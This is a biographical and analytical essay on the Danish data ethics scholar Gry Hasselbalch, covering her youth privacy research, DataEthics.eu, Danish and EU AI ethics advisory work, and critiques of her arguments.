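# Gry Hasselbalch: a professional biography of the Danish data ethics scholar and EU AI adviser

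## Children's internet safety and young people's privacy, up to 2015

Gry Hasselbalch is a Danish author and scholar who works on the ethics and politics of data and artificial intelligence (AI). According to her DataEthics.eu biography, she co-founded that organisation, sat on the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and holds a doctorate in data ethics. Before any of that, she worked in children's internet safety, and her most substantial research from those years is a study of how Danish teenagers used Facebook.

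Data ethics is the study and practice of what people and organisations should and should not do with data, beyond what the law requires. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, places binding duties on those who handle personal data, and authorities can fine those who break them. Even when a company has a user's valid consent, one can still ask whether it should collect so much data, or who gains from it, a question central to Hasselbalch's later "data ethics of power". In DataEthics.eu's *What is Data Ethics?* (2020), she places data ethics within a framework of fundamental rights and the GDPR, as a way of explaining those rights to engineers and businesses. She also notes that before 2016 people mostly used the term in the phrase "big data ethics", while she herself used the word "privacy" in the years up to 2015.

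### The Danish awareness centre

An awareness centre is a national body, part-funded by the EU, that informs children, parents and teachers about life online. The centres belong to the European Commission's Safer Internet Programme and are linked by the Insafe network. In *Is Personal Data Mine or There to be Mined?*, a 2016 session of the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum, an Insafe speaker said there were 32 centres. The Media Council for Children and Young People does this work in Denmark. Its *Awareness Centre Denmark* describes campaigns, guidelines for classroom and home, conferences, reports on children's online lives, and events for Safer Internet Day each February.

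According to her biography, Hasselbalch ran this centre for a decade, and a profile from the privacy professionals' association, IAPP's *Gry Hasselbalch*, credits her with ten years in Insafe. Neither gives a first or last year, and dated documents cover only roughly half the period. The earliest, from August 2010, is *Unge og online sociale netværk*, a doctoral thesis on how Danes aged 12 to 18 used social network sites. In it, Larsen (2010) thanked Hasselbalch and a colleague at the Media Council for their work together on a questionnaire. In 2012 she signed a report for Awareness Centre Denmark. The programme entry for a European workshop, EuroDIG's *When the public sphere became private* (2014), lists her as moderator for the Media Council, and in September 2014 she was still calling the council "my organisation". If the ten years ended about then, she started around 2004 or 2005, but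 no document confirms this. The dated documents don't give her job title either, so the claim that she ran the centre rests on the biography.

After a youth forum at the IT University in Copenhagen on Safer Internet Day, Hjorth, Wøldike and Hasselbalch (2012) complained in *Report from a Youth Forum on Safer Internet Day* that worries about bullying, hours spent online and children's supposed inability to protect their own privacy dominated public debate about young people and social media. They wanted young people to set the agenda. Two years earlier, Larsen had similarly found that teenagers described mostly good experiences while the public debate focused on danger. This stance was slightly unusual for a safety body, and it carried over into Hasselbalch's next research, in which teenagers were asked what they already did about privacy.

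### The Digitale Unge study

In 2013 the Media Council set up a think tank, Digitale Unge (Digital Youth), with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, the Consumer Council, the public broadcaster DR and Digital Identitet (also the name of the journalist Pernille Tranberg's website). In February the think tank ran a web survey of 327 teenagers aged 12 to 18 and 404 adults aged 30 to 59, and in October it held follow-up focus groups. Hasselbalch designed, conducted and analysed the focus groups with Rikke Frank Jørgensen of the Institute for Human Rights and Verner Leth of the Media Council.

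In the Danish report *Fokusgruppe-undersøgelsen*, Jørgensen, Hasselbalch and Leth (2013) describe 11 focus groups, four in Aarhus and seven in the Copenhagen area. Each group brought together four to eight classmates, both boys and girls, from the first or second year of upper secondary school for about an hour. The researchers asked how the students used social media in everyday life, how they protected their privacy, and what they knew about data collection, commercial use and surveillance. An English summary, DataEthics.eu's *Survey*, gives the participants' ages as 14 to 16, which cannot be right because it also quotes several 17-year-olds.

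Every student had a Facebook profile. One boy said that nobody looked at the school's website to find out about the school party, because the invitation came as a Facebook event. The students used text messages to reach their parents. They had worked out a detailed etiquette for Facebook and had moved much of their activity off the public wall into invitation-only groups for the class, the girls in the class or the football club. They were not supposed to post about their parents' divorce. A few kept political opinions off Facebook because they wanted to be free to change them later.

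The students thought most carefully about pictures. If a friend commented "delete" or even something like "yuck" under a photograph, whoever had posted it was expected to take it down, within a minute according to one girl. Students removed their names from embarrassing party pictures or hid them from their own timelines, knowing that the pictures stayed up. They reported pictures to Facebook only as a last resort, because this brought in an outside authority and they suspected that the company would stop listening to anyone who complained often. Some kept embarrassing pictures of their friends to use if those friends posted such a picture of them.

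The students knew much less about Facebook as a company. None had read the terms and conditions, and one boy thought doing so was pointless because you had to accept them anyway. Most had lied about their age to get past Facebook's minimum of 13. They knew that uploading a picture gave Facebook rights over it, but otherwise Jørgensen and colleagues found mostly rumour, such as the idea that your face might end up on the side of a bus in a distant country. The students worried about stolen card details and about Facebook starting to charge. They associated state surveillance with totalitarian countries, even though Edward Snowden's disclosures about the American National Security Agency were recent and one girl brought them up herself.

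According to the Danish report, only a handful of students tightened their privacy settings. But a year later Jørgensen, publishing as Joergensen, wrote in *The unbearable lightness of user consent* (2014) that all the students used Facebook's privacy tools. Both can be true if the tools were groups and timeline controls, which keep out classmates and parents but don't limit what Facebook collects.

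The sample of 68 students cannot be used to estimate percentages for Danish teenagers. The students came from six schools in and around Denmark's two largest cities, all were on the academic track, and according to Joergensen their teachers had asked around for students who found the topic interesting. They also spoke in front of classmates, which shows a group's norms but is less likely to reveal who breaks them. The recruitment probably exaggerates how carefully Danish teenagers in general managed their pictures. The finding that the students knew little about commercial data collection is more secure, because classmates less interested in online privacy are unlikely to have known more. The report's remarks on "digital dialects" have weaker support. It says that habits such as liking a picture out of politeness vary with geography, parents' education and ethnicity, and it backs this with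 quotations from two students in Copenhagen and one in Aarhus.

Unlike the focus groups, the February survey included younger teenagers and adults, and it could estimate how common a view was. Jørgensen and colleagues describe it as representative, and a random sample of 327 gives percentages accurate to about five points either way. The survey had found that privacy mattered to young people. The focus groups were held because it is harder to learn from a questionnaire what a 16-year-old means by privacy.

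### Reframing privacy in policy

The three researchers' material was used in two arguments about policy. Jørgensen's was about consent. European data protection law relied heavily on the idea that users control their data by agreeing to its use or refusing. For these students, taking part in social life meant agreeing, and Jørgensen concluded that consent loses its value as a safeguard when people see no alternative to giving it. She considered two substitutes, rules that follow the norms of each social context and stricter liability for companies, but was satisfied with neither.

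The other argument appeared in the online journal *First Monday* on 2 March 2015. Hasselbalch and Jørgensen (2015), in *Youth, Privacy and Online Media*, start from privacy as a human right that lawmakers have written into policy throughout the history of the web. Policymakers generally accept, they say, that the online public sphere has a different structure and strains the right in new ways. Yet they go on framing the right as if nothing had changed. The paper calls for a reformulation of "online privacy" in the global policy debate and argues that studies of what people do, like the one with the 68 students, should inform it. (The byline reads Hasselbalch Lapenta and Jørgensen; Hasselbalch used the longer surname in several documents of these years, which matters to anyone searching for her early work.)

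The Danish report helps to show what was wrong with the old view of private as the opposite of public. It deliberately avoided that definition because it did not match how the students lived. A closed group for 25 classmates, for example, is neither private nor public. One boy said that private life was not just depicted on Facebook: "It is Facebook." A policy that protects only what people keep to themselves, and treats anything they post as no longer private, does little for him. The interviews support that criticism, but they cannot settle how privacy should be defined instead. They are also a poor guide to commercial data collection, which is half of the problem, because the students barely thought about it.

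EuroDIG's *Privacy and data protection* lists a proposal that Hasselbalch submitted to a European meeting on internet governance on behalf of Digitale Unge. In it, she wrote that young people's idea of privacy largely reflected the campaigns aimed at them, which taught them to look after their image. She wanted education to move on to "a more sophisticated understanding among youth of data flow and privacy". Campaigns for young people were part of an awareness centre's job, so her criticism also concerned her own line of work.

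### Privacy as innovation

Her other project of the period addressed companies and governments. In 2012 the European Commission had proposed the reform that became the GDPR, and business groups objected that it would damage innovation. DataEthics.eu's *Privacy Embedded in Innovation* (2016), a chapter from a later book, quotes a director of the British industry lobby CBI, who warned of "restrictive controls and high cost-burdens on innovation and investment". Hasselbalch wanted to counter this objection by presenting privacy as something companies could invent and sell.

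She tried the idea out in Bali on 24 October 2013, the same month as the focus groups, at a workshop she had organised with the media researcher Gitte Stald. In the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Privacy as Innovation* (2013), she says the aim is to "rebrand privacy". In her account, people on the early web valued anonymity as a chance to experiment with identity and challenge power. Later, privacy came to be seen as a cover for crime and an obstacle to everything social and shared. Now, she thought, users embraced social media but still wanted to set their own boundaries. She said privacy was becoming a market demand, "at least I think so", and pointed to the popularity of Snapchat, whose messages disappear after the recipient has seen them.

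The panel gave her a mixed reception. Max Senges of Google said that his company had built many privacy settings but people did not use them. Jacqueline Beauchere of Microsoft preferred technical solutions to legislation because laws are hard to undo. Malgorzata Steiner, from the Polish government, answered that legal standards can drive innovation, and cited research that found more innovation in energy efficiency in countries that had introduced environmental rules early. A young Spanish developer wanted a peer-to-peer Facebook that kept each user's data on their own computer. A young Dutch entrepreneur, who had sold many sunglasses through Facebook's targeted advertising, was happy with the site as it was.

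The Media Council ran a second workshop in Istanbul on 3 September 2014 with the Dutch organisation ECP and the University of Copenhagen. The network's own page, DataEthics.eu's *Privacy as Innovation*, says that the network began at this session, whereas IAPP's biographical note dates both the debates and the network to 2013. The transcript fits the 2014 date better, since Hasselbalch closed the session by asking people to write to her if they wanted to continue. The network brought together independent experts, academics, developers, journalists and civil society groups. It presented privacy as "an economic and social investment" and sought common practical principles so that digital businesses in different countries would compete on equal terms.

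The weak point was demand for privacy. Hasselbalch's co-moderator in Istanbul, the privacy lawyer Bart Schermer, said that privacy had no real market value at the time because everyone claimed to want it and then flocked to the services that protected it least (Internet Governance Forum's *Privacy as Innovation II* (2014)). Pim ten Thije, on the youth panel, said that young people did not care, or did not know. An audience member asked why privacy should depend on the market when governments appoint inspectors for cosmetics. The findings from Hasselbalch's own focus groups were consistent with Schermer's view. The students badly wanted control, but over which of their friends and family saw what, and Snapchat offered that. Another member of the youth panel, Olivia Bang Brinck, objected that Snapchat kept the supposedly vanished pictures in its database.

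Tranberg, who was also on the panel and later co-founded DataEthics.eu with Hasselbalch, called for services that protect privacy by default, even before customers ask for them. She also called for EU money to support the companies that build these services.

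## Founding DataEthics.eu and advising the Danish government, 2015 to 2018

Hasselbalch and Pernille Tranberg met in 2013, the year Tranberg's Digital Identitet and the Media Council worked together in Digitale Unge. They organised "crypto parties", sessions on digital self-protection for children and teachers. According to DataEthics.eu's *Data Ethics*, the two started the organisation while writing a book together, and the lawyer Birgitte Kofod Olsen was the third founder. DataEthics.eu's *About* dates the founding to August 2015 and calls the organisation a "ThinkDoTank", a think tank that also runs practical projects.

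### The founders and their organisation

Tranberg had reported for the daily *Politiken* and edited the consumer magazine *Tænk*. With Steffan Heuer, she had also written *Fake It* (2012), a book about big data and how people can defend themselves against it. Olsen has a doctorate in data protection and biometrics and was the first chair of the Danish Council for Digital Security, from 2012 to 2015. Hasselbalch brought her research on teenagers and her contacts from the UN's internet governance meetings. Olsen chairs the organisation, Tranberg directs advocacy and communications, and Hasselbalch is academic director, responsible for research.

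Marianne Steen was involved early on, but there is no good evidence that she was a founder. She appears in a group photograph with the other three, wrote for the website (Steen, 2016) and left in 2017. DataEthics.eu calls only Hasselbalch, Tranberg and Olsen co-founders. *Pernille Tranberg*, a conference biography from 2018, names Catrine Byrne Søndergaard as a fourth founder, but according to DataEthics.eu she joined only in 2017. The biography probably lists the team at the time.

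DataEthics.eu is a voluntary association with a small budget, and its team works unpaid apart from modest fees on funded projects. The association refuses sponsorship from companies that it thinks handle data unethically, including Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. In 2018 the Open Society Foundations gave it a grant to develop the organisation, and in 2019 Luminate, part of the Omidyar Group, paid for a white paper on public purchasing of AI. In 2020 and 2021 it earned a fee as ethics partner in a project financed by the Danish Industry Foundation. DataEthics.eu names these funders but not the sums. Tranberg and Olsen also advise companies on data in their own work, so they have a professional interest in companies taking data ethics seriously.

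With this money and a lot of unpaid work, the team publishes a newsletter and articles, does research, lists alternatives to the big technology companies' products and holds conferences. At its forum in Copenhagen in September 2017, Gregoire Marino of the period-tracking app Clue described how the company had put its privacy policy into language users could follow (DataEthics.eu).

In 2024, according to the European Commission's profile of Hasselbalch, the organisation received the honorary award of the Danish Libre Prize. The award was for its work on "data ethics for digital freedom" since 2015. In DataEthics.eu's notice of the award, the team admitted that it sometimes felt "everything is uphill". By 2026 digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its digital services without depending on foreign companies, had become prominent in the organisation's work. A decade earlier, the founders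 had put more of their hope in customers. To support digital sovereignty, DataEthics.eu offers a list of mainly European and open-source tools. Its *Public Lecture*, which announces a talk with Tranberg, describes Denmark's dependence on American technology companies as a challenge to European values and singles out schools and municipalities as places to start.

### The 2016 book

Hasselbalch and Tranberg (2016) based their argument in *Data Ethics – The New Competitive Advantage* on a comparison with corporate environmental responsibility. Twenty years earlier, few companies had taken being green very seriously. By 2016, investors demanded it, the law required it and there was a thriving market for it. They predicted that data ethics would develop in the same way, "just much faster".

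Many online services were free because they tracked their users and sold advertising aimed at them. Hasselbalch and Tranberg argued that users had started to resist this with ad blockers, encrypted services and false names. They thought a company that collected only the data it needed, and was open about it, would win the customers that others were losing. Beyond obeying the law, they said, business leaders should ask whether they would accept a practice as consumers and want their children to grow up with it.

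The book has more than 50 examples of companies that do something right, although the authors endorse none of them. One is SpiderOak, an online storage service that cannot read the files it stores because they are encrypted and only the customer's password, entered on the customer's own computer, can unlock them. Use of SpiderOak grew by 150 per cent in the months after Edward Snowden's disclosures, but the book does not give the earlier number of users, and a small service can grow quickly without threatening a large competitor.

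One of the book's warnings is about the American retailer Target, which developed an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from their data and estimate their due dates, so that it could send them advertisements for baby products. A father complained that Target was sending these advertisements to his 16-year-old daughter, then found out that she was pregnant. This is an awkward case for a book about competitive advantage, because it also reports that sales of products for pregnant women rose by up to 30 per cent. Thieves later stole data on up to 70 million Target customers, at considerable cost to the company, but that was a security failure and is little evidence of whether profiling is profitable.

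The evidence about customers is mixed too. In one experiment the book describes, people used a specially built search engine to buy batteries or sex toys with their own credit cards. When the results listed only the shops, they bought the cheapest product. When the results also showed clearly how well each shop protected privacy, they paid about 5 per cent more on average to buy from the most protective shops. But a University of Pennsylvania survey found that Americans who knew what happened to their data were more likely to trade it for a discount, apparently because they had given up on controlling it.

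A purely commercial case for data ethics gives companies no reason to act ethically when doing so is unprofitable. Hasselbalch and Tranberg partly answered this objection by arguing that data ethics is necessary for society as well as for a company's survival, and by dividing responsibility between regulators, businesses and individuals. They wanted the authorities to enforce the GDPR equally against companies from outside the EU and to back it up with competition and consumer law. They also conceded that privacy would be "for the elite" until prices fell and firmer rules developed. On this reading, profit is meant to speed up a change that has other justifications. But in cases like Target's, where the unethical choice is profitable and may be legal, they can appeal only to the company's conscience or its fear of angry customers. In *Making sense of data ethics* (2019), Hasselbalch instead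 asked about the interests and power behind the data ethics debate itself.

### Five principles

DataEthics.eu's *Data Ethics Principles* are less accommodating to business. The first of the five, the human being at the centre, puts human interests above commercial and institutional ones without exception. Under individual data control, people should have the main say over how and in what context others use their data. Transparency means that they can understand the purpose of the processing, the interests behind it and the risks. Accountability means that organisations are responsible for reducing harm, including harm from their subcontractors. Under equality, organisations should consider the power relations that data systems create or reinforce, and take special care with people who are vulnerable to profiling.

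Target's decision is a good test of the second principle, individual data control. The accompanying questionnaire includes questions about whether a company predicts individuals' behaviour or only looks for patterns, and whether users can influence the values and rules behind their profiles. Target predicted individual pregnancies, and the women had no say in it. Its managers could have studied which products expectant parents often buy together and arranged the shelves accordingly, without scoring any customer. They could also have sent baby offers only to people who signed up for them. Either way, the teenager would not have received advertisements she hadn't asked for. But Target would have lost the chance to reach customers before they had told anybody, which was what made the algorithm valuable.

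Following the principle can cost a company money, and the questionnaire has no pass mark. Companies answer the questions themselves, and a company that admits to predicting individual behaviour can continue to do so. One question covers external audits, but the questionnaire does not require them.

### IEEE P7006 and the personal AI agent

From 2017 Hasselbalch also worked on technical ways for individuals to control their data. On 23 March 2017 IEEE, an international engineers' association that writes technical standards, approved project P7006. The planned standard would describe the parts needed for an AI agent that acts for one person and follows that person's values and rules. If a shop's system requested someone's address and purchase history, the agent could check the request against its owner's rules, release the address for a delivery and refuse the purchase history. People cannot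 answer every such request themselves, and computers increasingly exchange data without any human looking at it.

Hasselbalch was vice-chair of the IEEE working group on a standard for personal data AI agents, and Katryna Dow of the company Meeco was chair. Both titles appear in the form that authorised the project, IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), and in DataEthics.eu's *IEEE New Standards Project*. The biography on the sales page for Hasselbalch and Tranberg's book calls her "co-chair", but the authorisation form is the better source.

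An agent of this kind is useful only if companies agree to deal with it. A key goal on IEEE's form is therefore to teach governments and companies why this would be in their own interest, which is the business case again. The group expected about 35 participants and planned to submit the standard for final approval in August 2018. The project's authorisation ran to the end of 2021. StandICT.eu's undated database entry, *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent*, still lists the project as "under development", with no publication date. Work in this field can be slow. IEEE (2026) published a related standard on machine-readable privacy terms more than eight years after authorising it, but there is no sign that it has published P7006.

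### The Danish expert group

In March 2018 the Danish government set up an Expert Group on Data Ethics, after a decision by its Disruption Council, a forum on technological change. The group had to propose ways for companies to handle the ethical problems of using data while keeping Denmark's private sector competitive. Christiane Vejlø, who runs the media company Elektronista, chaired it. Eight of the 12 members came from companies, including IBM and the telecommunications firm TDC. The others were two professors, the chairman of the engineers' association IDA, and Hasselbalch, representing DataEthics.eu. According to the Danish Ministry of Business's *The Danish Government appoints new expert group on data ethics*, the chief executives of TDC and the retailer Matas also sat on the Disruption Council.

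The members held public "conversation salons" and delivered a unanimous report in November. In the Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics' *Data for the Benefit of the People* (2018), they made nine recommendations:

1. The government should establish an independent council for data ethics.
2. Company directors and employees who work with data should take a data ethics oath.
3. Companies should have a digital toolbox of guidelines, examples and tests.
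4. The largest companies should declare their data ethics policy in their annual reports.
5. A seal should show consumers which products meet data ethics requirements.
6. Schools, researchers, companies and public media should raise the population's knowledge of the subject.
7. Denmark should promote its approach abroad, for instance through an annual summit.
8. The state should support new businesses that build on data ethics.
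9. Public authorities should buy or develop only digital products that are "data-ethical".

The group's values include putting human dignity above profit. But most of the reasons it gives concern trust, markets and competitive advantage, much as in the 2016 book, and the report includes a quotation calling data ethics "the new green". Hasselbalch may have brought some of these arguments to the group, but its mandate had a similar focus. The report doesn't show who proposed what, so credit for the recommendations belongs to all 12 members.

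The oath commits a company to prioritising responsible data use. The rest of it consists of nine questions that a company could answer honestly without changing its practices, such as how it avoids collecting unnecessary data and who gains or loses from its decisions.

### What became of the recommendations

The government took up at least six of the nine. The business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet) included the council, the toolbox, the company declaration, the seal, the effort to raise public knowledge and the ambition to lead internationally in its plan, *Dataetiske tiltag for erhvervslivet*. The toolbox now exists and contains guidelines, case studies and tools for assessing algorithms.

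The declaration became law in 2020, when parliament added section 99d to the Financial Statements Act. The section required large companies, for financial years starting in 2021 or later, to report on their data ethics policy or explain why they had none. It did not require the policy to be a good one. The expert group had deliberately left the content to the companies, hoping that investors and competitors would put pressure on them. The group modeled the requirement on the social responsibility reports that about 1,200 large Danish companies had had to make since 2009. It is unconfirmed whether the requirement remains unchanged in 2026.

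Business associations and the Consumer Council launched a seal, D-mærket, in 2021. It goes to companies rather than individual products and covers IT security as well as responsible data use. Its status in 2026 is also unconfirmed. The expert group wanted the new council to maintain and promote the oath, but the council's description of its work in 2026 does not mention it, and there is no evidence that many companies adopted it.

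The government set up the council in April 2019, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Data Ethics Council*, and gave it a wider remit than the expert group had proposed. The group's mandate covered only business, although its members noted that the public sector needed attention too. The council covers both sectors and is still active. Under its chair Johan Busse, it proposed in December 2025 that the police should use facial recognition only in four narrow situations, and in June 2026 it released a tool for discussing AI projects in health and welfare.

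*Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a September press release from Dataetisk Råd, discusses a profiling tool that a Danish government agency had used to estimate which newly unemployed people were at risk of long-term unemployment. One of the inputs was whether a person was of "non-Western origin". In 2022 the Board of Equal Treatment found that this was not unlawful discrimination. The council again distinguished between what is legal and what is right, arguing that a lawful tool is not necessarily ethically sound.

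## The EU expert group on AI and the doctorate on data ethics, 2018 to 2021

By the time the Danish expert group delivered its report, Hasselbalch was also advising the European Commission. In *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), the Commission announced on 14 June that it had appointed 52 people from academia, business and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Hasselbalch was one of them. She had started a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen in 2017, so for about two years she helped to write ethics guidelines while studying how such documents are developed.

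### The group and its guidelines

The Commission does not have to follow the advice of its expert groups. It had about 700 of them at the time, according to Hasselbalch's *Culture by design* (2020). The lawyer Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the AI group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that its members came from 28 countries and that 44 per cent were women. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM. Including lobby associations brought the total to 26, half the group. There were also four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

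The group published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and published the final version on 8 April 2019. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Starting from fundamental rights, it set out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about a system and intervene in it.
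2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, resists attacks and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data, checks its quality and controls access to it.
4. Transparency: others can trace and explain what the system does.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developer avoids unfair bias and makes the system accessible.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the developer considers the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
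7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The guidelines end with a list of practical questions for developers. Smuha explains that the group wanted to keep voluntary guidelines from becoming an "empty PR-exercise". Companies and institutions tested the list until December 2019, and the group presented a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, on 17 July 2020, according to eucrim's *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist*.

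In June 2019 the group had also made 33 policy and investment recommendations to the EU and its member states. It wanted governments to support trustworthy AI through public purchasing, treat European data-sharing infrastructure as a public utility, and make new laws for high-risk uses such as the mass scoring of citizens. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, found serious shortcomings in the recommendations. The group completed its work in July 2020 with a document on the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

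Hasselbalch's share of the work is hard to isolate because the group published everything jointly. In its profile of her, the Commission credits her only with having "contributed to the development" of the guidelines. Her one specific claim, in a footnote to *Culture by design*, is that the group changed "Trusted AI" to "Trustworthy AI" in its title at her suggestion, after she had talked to the philosopher Sille Obelitz Søe. A workshop report from September 2018 still has "Trusted AI", while the December draft has "Trustworthy AI". These dates fit her account, but the claim that she suggested the change rests on her word.

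Hasselbalch and Søe (2019) explain the reasoning in *Why trust in AI is not enough*, a blog post published that September, five months after the guidelines. They write that people may trust a company simply because its public relations are good. A trustworthy company is competent to do what people trust it to do, and committed to doing it. The new word, "trustworthy", therefore moved attention from the public's attitude to the developers' conduct.

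### Metzinger's criticism

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the group and became its best-known critic. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando were responsible for defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry representatives then successfully pressed the group to delete the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable".

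Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, as a driving force. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The digital rights organisation Access Now, another member, said it too had objected to industry's dominance and pushed for red lines, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

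Most of the subjects on Metzinger's list remained as "critical concerns" at the end of the guidelines, but the group dropped the idea that no benefit could justify these uses. For instance, a city that wanted to use facial recognition to find missing children would have to weigh the benefits against the intrusion and document its reasons. Under a red line, the city could still have used the system, because the guidelines are voluntary, but it could not have called the system trustworthy by the group's standard.

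Academics as well as industry pressed for deletions. Metzinger also wanted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that develop consciousness or escape human control. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both academics, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in, and the group reduced it to a footnote. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger wrote that he was not proud of the compromise but that it was still the best document in the world on the subject.

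Smuha's case for a mixed membership is the closest thing to a reply from the group, though she was writing in her own name. She argues that ethicists alone cannot say what a developer should do to make a system transparent, so the group also needed engineers, lawyers and companies that use AI. That is a good reason to include companies, but it does not justify giving them half the seats.

Hasselbalch's articles about the group don't mention Metzinger. In *Culture by design* she notes that the members' interests were constantly disputed in public, but she doesn't say whether the critics were right. Her post with Søe bears on another of Metzinger's objections, that trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Hasselbalch and Søe agree that trustworthiness is a property of people, but think that people might delegate it to systems. They don't explain how a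 machine could be committed to anything, so Metzinger's argument about machines is stronger. He could still accept their main demand, that developers and companies be trustworthy.

They also wanted different things from the Commission. Metzinger wanted binding, enforceable rules. When the Commission published its plans for regulation in a White Paper in February 2020, he and another ethicist in the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that it had not listened to its own experts (Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*). Hasselbalch was disappointed that the Commission had treated values mostly as a matter of legal compliance. She wanted it to fund ethical technology, research and education as well.

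### From the guidelines to the AI Act

In recital 27 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the legislators recall the 2019 guidelines and list the seven requirements, which they call "non-binding ethical principles". They encourage developers to apply the principles where possible and want them to serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Recitals explain a law's purpose but create no duties. The Act's text does not support the wording in a speaker biography for the BMJ's International Forum that the guidelines "were transferred into" the Act.

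The binding articles of the AI Act include much of what is in the group's guidelines. Under Articles 10 to 15, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, must check their training data for bias, keep records, give clear instructions, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. But these duties do not apply to most AI systems, while the group wrote its guidelines for all of them. The Act also leaves environmental effects largely to the voluntary codes in Article 95. Article 5 does ban some uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Both bans resemble the red lines that the group had removed.

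"Influenced" would be fairer than "transferred". Before the Act existed, the European Commission wrote that the seven requirements were guiding its legislative work. The group's vocabulary also appears in Article 1, where one purpose of the law is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*. If Hasselbalch's footnote is right, she deserves some credit for the word "trustworthy" there. Her own account of the guidelines is more modest than the biography's. In 2021 she wrote that such documents do not "govern", although they may inspire new laws, standards and education.

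### "Making sense of data ethics"

Two months after the guidelines, on 13 June 2019, *Internet Policy Review* published the article in which Hasselbalch introduced the data ethics of power. She asked why European policymakers had set up so many data ethics committees just after agreeing on the GDPR, a law on much the same subject. Critics called the committees toothless, or suspected "ethics washing", which means talking about ethics to avoid regulation.

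She drew on policy documents, speeches, press material and public debates from 2015 to 2018, and on her own work in committees. She also spoke with nine people: two policy advisers, four officers of European institutions, a data protection commissioner, a parliamentarian and a country's representative at the Council of Europe. All nine were anonymous so that they could speak more freely than their institutions might like, and she quotes four of them.

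Her explanation begins with the philosopher James Moor, who argued in 1985 that computers create "policy vacuums", situations for which nobody has made rules, so people have to decide what they value. The GDPR negotiations involved many more parties than those for its predecessor, the 1995 directive, which privacy experts and national commissioners had drafted without business. One adviser told Hasselbalch that a core group of officials and politicians who believed in privacy had got a compromise close to that belief. He added that people start talking about values when their interests conflict. She concluded that data ethics initiatives are open-ended "spaces of negotiation", in which interest groups compete to define what data ethics means. These initiatives add to the law and do not replace it.

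She ends with an example from October 2018, when a working group spent a long time discussing whether to write its documents in Google Docs. Some members thought Google did not comply well enough with European data protection law, while another protested, "These are just tools!" The disagreement was also about whose rules the group would work under.

The finding is plausible but very general, since members of almost any policy committee negotiate between competing interests. Hasselbalch claims more specifically that European policymakers used data ethics to defend what they saw as European values against large American technology companies, and she supports this with quotations. But all nine interviewees came from the policy side. Nobody from a technology company explains what their company hoped to gain, which is a serious omission in a study of competing interests.

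### Data interests

*Culture by design* applies the same idea to the EU's AI policy of 2018 and 2019. The Commission's first AI strategy, published in April 2018, was an economic plan in which values were a minor part. A year later, "trustworthy AI" was Europe's answer to the United States and China. Hasselbalch calls this a cultural interest in data and identifies four parts: an effort to steer AI while it was still new in society, a foundation in European rights and data protection law, a way of training and guiding the people who build AI, and a European infrastructure for sharing data.

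Krarup and Horst (2023), in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, give economics a larger role. They analysed all official EU documents on AI and asked how ethics related to building a common market. Some of Hasselbalch's evidence is consistent with their reading, since the expert group presented ethical technology as a competitive advantage.

In her second article for *First Monday*, *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence* (2021), Hasselbalch turned from policy to design. She defines a data interest as a motive built into a system so that the system handles data in a way that serves that motive. She searched the ethics guidelines for metaphors about data and sorted them into five themes, each with questions for designers: data as a resource, as power, as a regulator, as eyes and as risk.

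One of her cases is Predictim, an app that analysed babysitters' social media posts and gave parents a personality report with a risk score. The developers wanted more data to improve the product, and the parents wanted to know whom they were hiring. The babysitters may have wanted to keep their posts out of the analysis, or at least to read the report, which only the parents could see. Facebook and Twitter, which had their own interest in the data, banned the app. Its chief executive replied that everyone looks people up on social media.

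Hasselbalch does not put her five sets of questions to Predictim, but they fit it well:

- **Resource:** The babysitters supply the data, while the parents and the company benefit.
- **Power:** A bad score can cost a babysitter the job, and she cannot dispute a report she has never seen.
- **Regulator:** The company could satisfy the letter of a privacy law by asking for her consent, but refusing might cost her the job.
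- **Eyes:** The parents see the score but perhaps not the reasons for it, and the babysitter sees neither.
- **Risk:** The parents fear a dangerous babysitter. She fears that the software will take a joke for a threat.

A designer who took these answers seriously might show the babysitter the report first and let her correct it, or leave out the score.

The questions are less useful for settling a conflict. Hasselbalch wants designers to resolve conflicts "to the benefit of the human being", but this principle doesn't help them choose between the parents and the babysitter, who are all human. Her concern about unequal access to information favours the babysitter, although parents who leave a child with a stranger also lack information. She calls the framework a "compass" and acknowledges that it is not comprehensive.

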